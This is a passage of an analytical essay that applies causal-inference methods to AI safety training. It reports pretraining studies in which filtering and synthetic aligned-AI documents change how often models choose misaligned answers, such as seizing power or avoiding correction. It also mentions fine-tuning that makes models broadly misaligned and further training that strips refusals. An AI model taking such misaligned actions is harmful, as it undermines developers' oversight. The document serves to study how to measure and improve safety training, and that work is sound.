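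Stensrud and colleagues imagine a surgically implanted transporter that carries cholesterol past the brain's small vessels, giving those vessels the benefit of a statin without changing the risk of death. They argue that the effects of such components are well defined even though nobody can build the device, and that imagining it clarifies what people mean when they debate whether statins protect against dementia. They also warn that it is hard to judge whether the identification conditions hold when a treatment is split in such a convoluted way. I think this warning matters more in practice than their argument, because nobody has experience with the device that would suggest whether it leaves survival unchanged.

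Valtanen and colleagues object that requiring a feasible split may be too restrictive, since a lifestyle programme, for example, inevitably affects many causes of illness and death. They analyse such programmes with cross-world effects, which lead to the same formulas as separable effects. They can then produce an estimate without naming any components, but they must again rely on assumptions that no experiment can test. Alternatively, a clinic could offer dietary advice and exercise classes separately, even though neither acts on only one kind of illness. Researchers could then study the effects of these components without calling them direct and indirect.

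### When a component affects both events

*A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings* (Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues, 2021) develops that option. Its definition of a component requires only that a future study could assign the component separately. The meaning of a component's effect depends on how the component acts, which the definition does not specify.

Their main example is the SPRINT trial, which compared intensive with standard treatment of high blood pressure. The event of interest is acute kidney injury, and the competing event is death. One component of the drugs acts on receptors in the kidneys, and the other lowers blood pressure throughout the body. The second component affects kidney injury in two ways, because low blood pressure can injure the kidneys and also changes the risk of death.

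If the kidney component affects death only through kidney injury, there is *partial isolation*. The kidney component's separable effect is then purely direct, although it omits the direct harm from low blood pressure. The remaining component's effect includes both direct and indirect routes. Statins and diabetes may have the reverse structure. One component might cause weight gain, which affects both diabetes and survival, while the cholesterol component affects diabetes only by keeping people alive to develop it.

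In these cases, researchers can still predict the missing arms from a two-arm trial if they record the shared causes during follow-up and can divide them into two groups, with each component directly affecting only its own group. If both components directly change blood pressure, the two original arms are not enough. The same problem arises when both parts of a cigarette cause inflammation.

Stensrud and colleagues analysed 30 months of follow-up for about 2,600 SPRINT participants aged over 75. Intensive treatment raised the risk of kidney injury by 0.01 (0.00 to 0.03) and changed the risk of death by −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.00). The estimated effect of the kidney component on kidney injury, with the rest of the intensive treatment in place, was 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.02). This gives no sign that removing the component would protect the kidneys, but the interval is far wider than the total effect on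 kidney injury.

They also propose a sensitivity analysis for unrecorded common causes, which recalculates the result assuming that the first dismissible component condition fails by a chosen amount. A trial of the components could measure this amount, which is not true of the corresponding amount in many analyses of natural effects.

### Later extensions

Some outcomes are undefined after a competing event, such as a patient's quality of life after death. Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2023) address this in *Conditional separable effects* by fixing the component that affects survival and varying the other one. If the second component has no effect on survival, the same patients survive whether it is on or off, so it is fair to compare their quality of life. These patients are easier to find than the group behind the survivor average causal effect, because they are the survivors under one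 setting of the first component.

The earlier SPRINT analysis estimated the effect of being assigned to a treatment, but many participants did not keep to theirs. *Encoding and Inference on Separable Effects for Sustained Treatments* (González-Pérez, Wanis and colleagues, 2025) extends separable effects to treatments that people take repeatedly. It defines the effects as those that would occur if everyone continued with the components they started on. The method records at each visit whether a participant is still following the original plan, so the treatment does not have to be split again at every time point. Its isolation conditions allow a component to affect an event by changing adherence, because the hypothetical intervention holds adherence fixed.

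This question is harder to answer with the same data, since only people who kept to their treatment contribute directly. The estimated 30-month risk of kidney injury was 0.206 with both intensive components and 0.308 (interval 0.049 to 0.608) without the kidney component. The difference of −0.102 suggests that the kidney component is protective, but its interval runs from −0.322 to 0.412. The method may be sound, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether the component helps or harms.

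A treatment may act through both an ordinary mediator and a competing event. Deng, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint*, study vaccines that might prevent infection without symptoms. A first infection with symptoms is the competing event, and an immune response measured after vaccination is the mediator. They divide the vaccine into three components, one acting on the immune response, one on infection without symptoms and one on infection with symptoms. Switching these on in turn splits the total effect into three parts.

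Deng and colleagues show that natural and separable effects give the same formula here, and that interventional effects do too if the random draws follow the distributions seen in the trial. As in the cigarette example, the numbers are the same but the assumptions differ, and only the separable version adds an assumption that a future trial of the components could test. If an unrecorded cause influences both kinds of infection, the part of the effect through the immune response can still be identified, as can the sum of the other two parts, but those two can't be identified separately.

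They demonstrate the method on a mock dataset of 5,000 participants, built to resemble a trial of an oral against an injected COVID-19 vaccine. They estimate that the oral vaccine reduced asymptomatic infections by 0.011, of which 80.8% was direct, 40.1% came through the immune response and −20.9% came through the competing event, symptomatic infection. The last share is negative because preventing symptomatic infections leaves more people at risk of asymptomatic ones. The standard error of the total effect was 0.022, twice the estimate, so even the effect's sign is uncertain.

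## When training components can be varied separately

In the DES trial, researchers had data from only two of the four arms they wanted and had to use assumptions to infer the results of the other two. A developer who combines data filtering with preference tuning can train a model for each of the four combinations. The table below continues the invented example in which a package lowered the rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests from 40% to 10%.

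| | Without preference tuning | With preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 40% | 10% |
| With filtering | 36% | 10% |

This is a *crossed experiment*, which tries every combination of the components. Subtracting one combination's rate from another's gives the effects. Filtering lowers the rate by 4 points in an untuned model but doesn't change it in a tuned one. Preference tuning lowers it by 30 points without filtering and by 26 with it. The effects of each component alone add up to −34 points, but their joint effect is −30, so the interaction is +4.

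If combinations are assigned to runs at random, these comparisons are unconfounded and, as in the four-arm cigarette trial, don't depend on the isolation conditions. González-Pérez and colleagues add that patients in such a trial must stay in it and keep to their treatment. Training runs meet both requirements almost automatically.

The design supports the claim that filtering an untuned model prevents 4 harmful answers per 100 requests, but it doesn't show how the components work. The claim that missing knowledge prevents those 4 also requires the isolation conditions to hold.

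Even the component effects depend on "filtering" and "preference tuning" meaning the same thing in every cell of the table. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a training stage as the difference between the finished model and a model trained without that stage's updates but with all the others. Keeping the other updates the same can be hard in a real pipeline.

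### Changing one component and nothing else

The cleanest experiments leave the rest of the training data in place. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained one model with written reflections added to selected pretraining documents, without changing the order of the documents. A second model received reflections only in midtraining, so it was identical to the untreated model until then. A third received both. Together with the untreated model, these form a full 2×2 factorial experiment on early and late reflections. All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning.

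Adding whole documents is harder to vary separately. When Tice and colleagues mixed synthetic documents into pretraining, this also changed the order of the ordinary text. They suggest that the new order may have caused some of the fluctuations in their models' general abilities.

Some components can't be changed alone because they share a resource with others. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of small language models. One change replaced ordinary layers with "experts", of which only a few are active at a time. This kept active parameters at about 51 million but tripled the total to 161 million. Another added a gate to the model's attention layers and compensated by making other layers narrower. Sengupta therefore describes the results as comparisons of complete recipes. The estimate for the gate is valid, but it measures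 the combined effect of adding the gate and narrowing the other layers.

### What the model reads instead

Tice and colleagues kept their filtered corpus at full size by resampling the remaining text. They pretrained the filtered model on 500 billion tokens, of which only 453.5 billion were unique. "Filtering" here therefore means training on less text about AI and on some other text twice.

Two filters can also differ in what replaces the removed text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models without text on biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of pretraining. Their weak filter removed only those that a classifier also flagged, which was 4.96% of the total. They replaced the removed documents with others that had tripped the blocklist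 but passed the classifier, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. Comparing the two filters therefore partly compares how much harmless biology the models were trained on.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid most of this problem by filtering individual tokens. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one version, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In another, they also replace each medical word with a neutral marker. The rest of the document stays in place, so there is no gap to fill.

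If a developer has to remove whole documents, it could use a placebo filter that removes an equal number of randomly chosen documents and replaces them in the same way. Comparing the real filter with the placebo would separate the effect of which documents are removed from the effects of removal and repetition.

A component that adds text needs a similar check for the effect of repetition. *Similar Models Learn Differently* had only 219 million tokens of safety text and repeated it 2.3 times to fill a window of 500 million. The safety branch's advantage remained when each document was used only once, so repetition is unlikely to explain it.

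### Preference pairs that depend on the model

Preference tuning comes after filtering, so filtering can change what preference tuning consists of. This doesn't happen if every model learns from the same fixed pairs of answers. Tice and colleagues used one set of 270,000 pairs for all their models. The pairs may still affect one model more than another, and a crossed experiment can measure that interaction.

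Many developers instead use *on-policy* pairs, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs generated by the model in training or a recent version of it. A filtered model that knows little about weapons will write vague or mistaken answers to questions about them. It will then learn from its rejected answers to avoid something different from what an unfiltered model learns to avoid, even though the engineers follow the same instructions for both.

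The effect of tuning a model on pairs sampled from itself can depend heavily on the training stage before it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to reference answers. For Llama-3, one round of tuning on fixed pairs raised this rate by 3.1 points, and one round on the model's own pairs raised it by 9.5. For Zephyr, fixed pairs raised it by 12.7 points and the model's own pairs by 5.6. But after Zephyr had already had a round on fixed pairs, a round on its own pairs raised the rate by a further 12.5 points, more than twice the gain from starting with its own pairs.

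Using the same pairs in every arm can also introduce a bias if one of the models wrote them. *CroCo* (2026) tuned EuroLLM-9B on pairs from aya-3B and kept everything else the same. The gains shrank to at most 1.7 points and were often absent. *More is Less* (2025) reports that models tuned on their own answers were also the safest. If an unfiltered model writes the pairs for every arm, the unfiltered arm gets on-policy data and the filtered arm does not. Taking the pairs from a third model would be fairer.

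Alternatively, the developer can treat the rule as the component. Doctors in the SPRINT trial adjusted patients' drugs every month to reach a target blood pressure, and González-Pérez and colleagues treat that protocol as one fixed treatment even though the doses varied. Preference tuning on freshly sampled pairs is a well-defined treatment in the same way. The effect of filtering then includes its effect on the pairs. The developer could measure that part by tuning each model once on its own pairs and once on the other model's, which makes the source of the pairs a separate component.

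In some pipelines, this dependence is stronger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data, training a separate safety teacher from the resulting model, and then merging it with a more general teacher. Switching off the filtering would change the starting point of both teachers and of the model that learns from them. A developer could still compare the whole pipeline with and without filtering, but would have to train the safety teacher separately to hold it fixed.

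### Order, timing and dose

Order matters within pretraining as well as between training stages. *Similar Models Learn Differently* trained two branches on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, then tuned both on the same general preference pairs. Both branches refused harmful prompts less often after this tuning, but the drop was smaller in the branch trained on the safety text last. Across three sets of harmful prompts, its refusal rate fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points, compared with 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points for the branch trained on the safety text first.

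Timing is harder to change without also changing the amount. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started the same interventions at different points of pretraining. A later start meant less training on the modified text, so the comparison combines the effects of timing and amount. The crossed experiment on reflections has a milder version of this problem, because the model with both components was trained on every reflection twice. If early and late reflections together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, the reason may be that the second exposure adds less than the first.

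### Components that are mixtures

A preference dataset usually teaches several things at once. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) divides the reasons for preferring an answer into style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness, each with five finer features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in one human preference dataset, about 72 to 73% of both the chosen and the rejected answers were refusals, while the chosen answers were slightly longer and somewhat warmer in tone. Tuning on such pairs might affect length and tone more than refusal.

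The overall effect of preference tuning can even be the opposite of the expected increase in refusals. The general preference pairs in *Similar Models Learn Differently* reward helpfulness, and tuning on them cut refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch.

A crossed experiment with a mixed dataset still measures the effect of using that dataset, but that isn't necessarily the effect of teaching refusal. Where the parts matter, a developer can split the dataset and cross them. For instance, Tice and colleagues' 270,000 pairs included 26,000 safety examples, and a developer could replace only those with ordinary pairs. Splitting was informative in the study of final pretraining windows, which separated two kinds of text about AI safety. Discussions of norms and model behaviour contained more explicit refusals than the harmful scenarios and critiques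 did, but only the scenarios and critiques consistently protected refusal.

### Refusal as a competing event

The method from the prostate cancer trial can also be tried on a safety package by treating refusal as the competing event and a harmful answer as the event of interest. No published study appears to apply separable effects to refusals, so the following analysis is only an illustration.

Filtering is meant to change what an answer contains, and preference tuning is meant to change whether the model answers at all. The corresponding isolation conditions are:

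- **Filtering condition:** filtering does not change which requests the model refuses.
- **Tuning condition:** preference tuning does not change what the model says when it answers.

Write r(p, l) for the share of requests of kind l that a model refuses under tuning setting p, and h(f, l) for the share of its answers to such requests that are harmful under filtering setting f. If both conditions hold, and the kinds l capture whatever affects both refusal and content, the rate of harmful answers for any combination is

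P(harmful answer; f, p) = Σₗ P(L = l) × [1 − r(p, l)] × h(f, l).

This is the formula from the prostate cancer trial with a single interval. Using a single interval is less of a simplification here, because there is an answer to judge only if the model has not refused. A developer who had trained only the untreated model and the full package could use the formula to predict the other two. The table applies it to the invented example, with all requests of one kind.

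| | Refused | Harmful among answers | Harmful overall | Predicted from the two original models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 50% | 40% | |
| Filtering only | 10% | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| Preference tuning only | 80% | 50% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Both | 75% | 40% | 10% | |

Both predictions are wrong because filtering made the model refuse less, from 20% to 10% without tuning and from 80% to 75% with it. The filtering condition therefore fails, and the effect of filtering combines less harmful content with fewer refusals. The tuning condition holds on average, because tuning left the harmful share of answers unchanged, at 50% without filtering and 40% with it. So we can describe the effect of preference tuning as an effect through refusal, though averages may hide changes in individual cases.

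This matters for the apparent finding that filtering adds nothing to a tuned model. If a user removed the model's refusals by further training, the filtered version would give harmful answers to about 40% of requests and the unfiltered one to about 50%, assuming the newly answered requests resembled the others. The crossed experiment correctly shows no difference in harmful answers between the models as trained, but that result would be the wrong basis for deciding whether to filter a model that anyone can download.

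### Testing the isolation conditions

To test the filtering condition, a developer can compare refusal rates with and without filtering at each setting of preference tuning. Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison, giving their filtered and unfiltered models the same training to refuse medical questions, with three random seeds. Models trained on text with the medical words replaced by a marker refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Models trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

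The filtering condition therefore failed in their experiment, though filtering did not always weaken refusal. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing medical questions is easy for a model that only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but that recognising toxic text is harder because a model will have seen the same words in innocent contexts. If they are right, a developer can't assume that filtering will weaken or strengthen refusal, and should measure its effect for each subject and kind of filter.

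The tuning condition is harder to test because preference tuning changes which requests get an answer. Suppose half the requests are blatant and half are disguised. An untuned model answers all of them, and 80% of its answers to blatant requests and 20% of its answers to disguised ones are harmful, so half of its answers are harmful overall. If tuning makes the model refuse every blatant request, the harmful share of its answers drops to 20%, even though its answers to disguised requests stay the same.

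Comparing answers to the same prompts fixes this if both models answer those prompts at least sometimes. If the tuned model always refuses a prompt, a developer can write the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue, but the result may differ from an answer the model would have produced on its own.

The tuning condition is also open to some doubt. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) examined models at successive stages of training. From the DPO stage onwards, the researchers could impair the mechanism that produces harmful responses, not just its connection to refusal. This suggests that preference tuning reorganises more than the decision to refuse. It doesn't show that tuned models write less harmful answers when they do answer, and the paper notes that separating the effects of alignment training from those of additional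 training in general would take a controlled experiment.

All these tests require separate labels for refusals and harmless answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had marked as not harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either objected to the language or failed to produce anything usable. Filtered models probably produce many useless answers as well, and a developer who counted these as refusals would credit filtering with an effect on refusal that it doesn't have. A reply can also begin with an apology and then comply. This is a harmful answer, and counting it as a refusal would break the rule that no reply can be both.

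### The cost of every combination

Testing every combination of k components requires 2ᵏ models, which is 4 for two components and 32 for five. Tice and colleagues report that each pretraining run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so training all 32 models twice would take about 1.3 million.

Testing every combination of components takes less compute when the components come from later training stages, because the runs can share their earlier stages. For filtering and preference tuning, a developer needs two pretrained models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and can then tune a copy of each. But repeating the tuning with new seeds doesn't repeat the pretraining, so the estimated effect of filtering is still based on only one pretraining run of each kind.

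To reduce the number of training runs, researchers often add or remove one component at a time. This takes only k + 1 runs for k components, but it misses interactions. As *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out, two components that help only in combination would each look useless when added alone. Sengupta's gate had the opposite problem. Added alone to the basic model, it reduced the prediction error by 0.019 units, but on average across combinations with the other changes, it made almost no difference (+0.0018).

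A *fractional design* trains only a balanced selection of the combinations. This causes *aliasing*, which means that some effects cannot be told apart. Suppose a developer has three safety components, one of which is filtering, and trains four models instead of eight, one with each component alone and one with all three. Suppose also that filtering has no effect, while each of the other two components alone lowers the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20%, and the two together lower it to 15%.

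| Components | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Filtering only | 40% |
| Refusal training only | 20% |
| Preference tuning only | 20% |
| All three | 15% |

The two models with filtering average 27.5% harmful answers and the two without it average 20%, so filtering appears to raise the rate by 7.5 points. That difference comes entirely from the overlap between the other two components, so running more seeds would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

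Larger designs still have this problem, but they mix effects with interactions that are less likely to matter. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes, choosing those with an odd number of changes switched on. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) calls this kind of selection a Resolution V design. It separates single effects and pairwise interactions from one another, but mixes each single effect with a four-way interaction and each pairwise interaction with a three-way one. Sengupta's largest interaction might therefore be between two of the changes or among the other three.

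Ignoring three-way interactions is often reasonable for changes in model design. It is riskier for safety measures, which developers combine so that each one catches what the others miss. With two or three components, training a model with every combination is usually worthwhile.

### Repeated seeds

The interaction is the noisiest quantity in a crossed experiment because it combines four averages. If the harmful-answer rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per combination give the interaction a standard error of 2.3 points. The interaction of 4 points in the example would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 16 runs per combination, or 64 in all.

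Without repeated runs, researchers have to estimate the noise from the spread of the results. Sengupta first used a standard method that assumes most effects are zero and treats their spread as noise, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs. Repeating the runs gave 0.0036, less than a fifth as much. The first estimate was higher because many of the effects were real and the method had counted them as noise. Using the first estimate, Sengupta could distinguish the effects of only three of the five changes from zero. The second estimate raised that to four, along with several interactions.

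Two seeds per combination are few, as Sengupta acknowledges. Using the same seeds across combinations makes the comparison less noisy, because the models then train on identical batches of text. It also matters what the seeds varied. The three seeds in *Similar Models Learn Differently* covered fine-tuning, preference tuning and evaluation, so the spread between them is little evidence of how much variation repeated pretraining would add.

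### Cheaper substitutes

Small models make complete designs practical, but component effects can change with size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. In the largest model, replacing medical words with markers was so effective that an unfiltered model needed only a 7,000th of the computing power to match it on medical text. With document filtering, the unfiltered model needed about a 30th. Models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for the question-and-answer tests to show anything. A crossed experiment on small models would probably have understated the value of filtering, and might have ranked it below a component that doesn't improve with size.

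Another option is to start from a fully or partly pretrained model and vary only the last part of its pretraining. This works well for components that add text but poorly for filtering, because filtering the last few billion tokens won't remove what the model has already learned from dangerous documents.

Even the effect of added text depends on the model's starting point. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, adding 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when the model had already been trained on 49 billion tokens. After 504 billion tokens the advantage was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and after 4 trillion it was about 0.5. The effect seems to depend on what share of all the training text the safety text makes up. To reach the same 1% share at 4 trillion tokens, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text, and the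 experiment doesn't show whether that would restore the effect.

Later stages need to be realistic as well. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used only half of its fine-tuning data so that heavy tuning would not obscure the effects of pretraining. Its estimate therefore applies to lightly tuned models, and a developer who tunes heavily should expect a different and perhaps much smaller effect.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a training stage without retraining. Their method uses a linear approximation to follow the effect of each recorded update through the rest of the training run, then adds up the results for all the updates in the stage. This could help to decide which stages deserve an experiment. It cannot replace a crossed experiment, because the estimated effect of two stages together is always the sum of their separate estimates. The estimated interaction would therefore be zero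 for any pair of stages, including the pair in the example, where filtering prevents 4 harmful answers per 100 requests before tuning and none after it.

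## Crossed training runs: filtering and added examples of aligned AI

Tice and colleagues ran a crossed experiment with full pretraining, which cost about $35,000 per model. They wanted to know whether a language model learns how an AI behaves from text about AI, in which case stories about scheming machines might make a model more likely to scheme. They varied two components of the training data: a filter that removes text about AI, and a set of synthetic documents that show an AI behaving well. The paper's main comparisons omit the model with both components, but an appendix reports it, so the paper covers all four combinations.

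### The two components and the test

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

The filter is a list of terms. Some, such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" and "RLHF", were enough to remove a document by themselves. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues accepted many false alarms so that the list would catch all 230 documents about misbehaving machines in a labelled sample. It caught 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, including a news report on military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course. This component therefore removes neutral and favourable text about AI as well as alarming text.

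The added examples have a much narrower target. For each of 2,671 test questions, other language models wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the alternative. The documents imitate formats such as news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries. Together, they add about 1% to the training tokens.

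The full test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The *misaligned* answer typically gives the AI more power or protects it from correction. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Only the questions from articles and podcasts have matching documents. Every model answered each question in eight formats, combining four wordings with both orders of the answers.

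### Dividing the credit

The table gives the share of the base models' answers to the article questions that were misaligned. These models have finished midtraining but have not yet been tuned.

| | Without added examples | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| With filtering | 30.9% | 4.2% |

Filtering lowers the rate by 13.8 points on its own and by 5.0 points when the model also gets the examples. The examples lower it by 35.5 points on their own and by 26.7 points in a filtered model. Together, the two components lower it by 40.5 points. Their separate effects add up to 49.3 points, so the interaction is +8.8 points.

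Filtering's share of the total is 34% if we count it first and 12% if we count it second. The *Shapley value* removes the dependence on order by averaging over all the orders in which someone could add the components. It comes from the theory of games in which players cooperate and then share the winnings. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With two components there are only two orders:

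- filtering: ½ × (−13.8) + ½ × (−5.0) = −9.4 points
- added examples: ½ × (−35.5) + ½ × (−26.7) = −31.1 points

The two values add up to −40.5, and filtering's share is 23%. Every term in this average is a difference between two models that exist, so it needs no cross-world counterfactuals, unlike the average that Daniel and colleagues proposed for pathways.

With two components, the Shapley value gives each half of the interaction. This convention is reasonable for describing a finished package, but it can mislead someone making a decision. A developer who already adds the examples and is considering this filter should expect it to add 5.0 points, not 9.4.

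### Whether the components overlap

If the effects of filtering and the examples simply added up, the model with both would give misaligned answers −4.6% of the time. Since no rate can fall below zero, at least 4.6 points of the +8.8 interaction were unavoidable given how well each component worked alone. The interaction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two components are partly redundant.

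The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formulas for three common scales. If p₀₀ is the rate with neither component, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with each component alone, and p₁₁ is the rate with both, then the interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ on the additive scale and (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) on the multiplicative scale. The third scale replaces each rate p in the multiplicative formula with its odds, p / (1 − p), and the logarithm of the result is the interaction in *log-odds*.

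| Scale | Rate with both components if there were no interaction | Interaction | Value that means no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −4.6% | +8.8 points | 0 |
| Multiplicative | 6.4% | 0.66 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 5.3% | −0.25 | 0 |

The observed rate was 4.2%, higher than the additive prediction and lower than the other two. On the multiplicative scale, filtering removes 31% of misaligned answers alone and 54% when the model also gets the examples, so the components seem to reinforce each other. The interaction is −0.25 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.29 if the published errors for the four rates are independent, so these figures are compatible with no interaction.

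This is a general problem with claims about interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the level of the other on at least one scale. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, adds that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale, except when a factor raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another. VanderWeele and Knol (2018), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, call this exception a qualitative or "crossover" interaction.

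The additive scale is the right one for a developer who wants to know how many misaligned answers a component prevents, but it is a poor guide to pathways. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, cautions that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism. The same caution applies to training runs, so the +8.8 does not show that both components work by changing what the model expects an AI to do.

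The results on the textbook questions are no clearer as evidence of overlap. The rates are 39.6% with neither component, 21.7% with filtering, 5.9% with the examples and 4.0% with both. The additive interaction is larger, at +16.0 points, but 12.0 of those points were unavoidable because adding the two separate effects would give a rate of −12.0%, and a rate can't fall below zero. In log-odds the interaction is about +0.45, with a standard error of roughly 0.3, and its sign is opposite to that of the result on the article questions. Apart from the limit at zero, there is little evidence that the components either duplicate or reinforce each other.

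### After later tuning

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, followed by the same preference tuning. The next table gives the rates on the article questions without a *system prompt*, the standing instruction that a developer can place before a user's message.

| | Without added examples | With added examples |
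|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| With filtering | 30.8% | 15.6% |

The examples still lower the rate substantially, by 21.7 points alone and 15.2 in a filtered model. Filtering lowers it by 4.1 points alone but raises it by 2.4 when combined with the examples. The Shapley values are −18.45 for the examples and −0.85 for filtering. Filtering's value is close to zero because it averages a small benefit and a small harm, but a developer could easily conclude from it that filtering has no effect with or without the examples.

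If that reversal is real, it is a crossover interaction, and no change of scale would remove it. But variation between question formats alone gives each of filtering's two effects a standard error of about 2 points. The reversal also depends on the system prompt and on when the examples enter training, as the following table shows. The table's entries are filtering's effects on tuned models in percentage points, so a negative number means fewer misaligned answers.

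| System prompt | No examples | Examples throughout pretraining and midtraining | Examples in midtraining only | Examples after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.1 | +2.4 | −3.8 | −3.3 |
| "You are an AI assistant" | −9.6 | −1.8 | −2.7 | +0.1 |
| The same, with "helpful" | −7.8 | −3.3 | −4.0 | +0.8 |
| The same, with "helpful, honest, and harmless" | −5.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 | +3.0 |

Filtering helps in every row when there are no examples, but once a model has the examples, filtering's effect is at most 4 points in either direction. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't worth its complexity for a developer who adds examples, and that good examples matter more than the absence of bad ones. Their explanation is that a filtered model has rarely seen an AI make a high-stakes decision, while the examples show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it. They still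 expect filtering to be useful for some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

The conclusion is sound for this filter and these documents, but it does not extend to filtering in general, because the experiment compares filtering by a crude list of terms with adding text written to match the test. A more precise filter that kept the favourable text about AI might do better.

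The system prompt also complicates comparisons between base and tuned models. The prompts for the base models began by telling the model that it was an AI, but a tuned model without a system prompt is not told this. In runs without the added examples, filtering's effect seems to shrink from −13.8 to −4.1 after tuning. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the base models' prompts, it shrinks only to −9.6, so more than half of the apparent shrinkage may come from the change of prompt.

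With that closer match, we can treat tuning as a third component and average each component's effect over all six orders of adding them. The Shapley values are −7.6 points for filtering, −28.0 for the examples and +1.5 for tuning, so on average tuning made the models slightly worse. It lowered the rate by 3.7 points in the model with neither data component but raised it by 6.4 in the model with both. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in the safety data, which mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or the pursuit of power. This is plausible, but every tuned model went through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the increases.

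Other work suggests that the content of the tuning data can have a large effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One model was midtrained on 190 million tokens, including documents about a charter of fair rules. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%.

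In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so a questionnaire could have missed the change in behaviour. Baines and colleagues mostly had one run per condition, but a fall of 77 points is much larger than we would expect from ordinary variation between runs. The effect of added documents measured under one tuning recipe may not hold after a small change to that recipe.

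Tice and colleagues tested two kinds of further training. Training on nearly 1.9 million conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions left each model's rate of misaligned answers roughly unchanged. In the other test, they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. This made all of the models broadly misaligned, and neither filtering nor added examples of aligned AI protected them consistently.

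### Misaligned examples with the opposite result

Tice and colleagues also trained an unfiltered model with documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. As they expected, this model had a higher rate than the ordinary unfiltered model before tuning (50.8% against 44.7%), but after identical tuning its rate was lower (26.9% against 34.9%). The documents would therefore have looked harmful to a developer who tested only the base models and beneficial to one who tested only the tuned models.

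One possible explanation is that the documents act through two pathways with opposite effects. They may lead the model to predict that an AI will misbehave, and they may also give it a clearer internal representation of misbehaviour, which later tuning can suppress. Tice and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

The result did not hold when the misaligned documents were introduced late in training. After tuning, models that received them only in midtraining gave misaligned answers 44.6% of the time, and models that received them only after midtraining did so 45.7% of the time. Both rates are well above the unfiltered model's 34.9%. These models were also trained on about a tenth as much of the material, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

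The early-exposure run may also be unusual. Its misalignment rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any tuning, even though the share of misaligned documents in its data had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain this. A second run would show whether the fall and the low rate after tuning recur.

### One run in each cell

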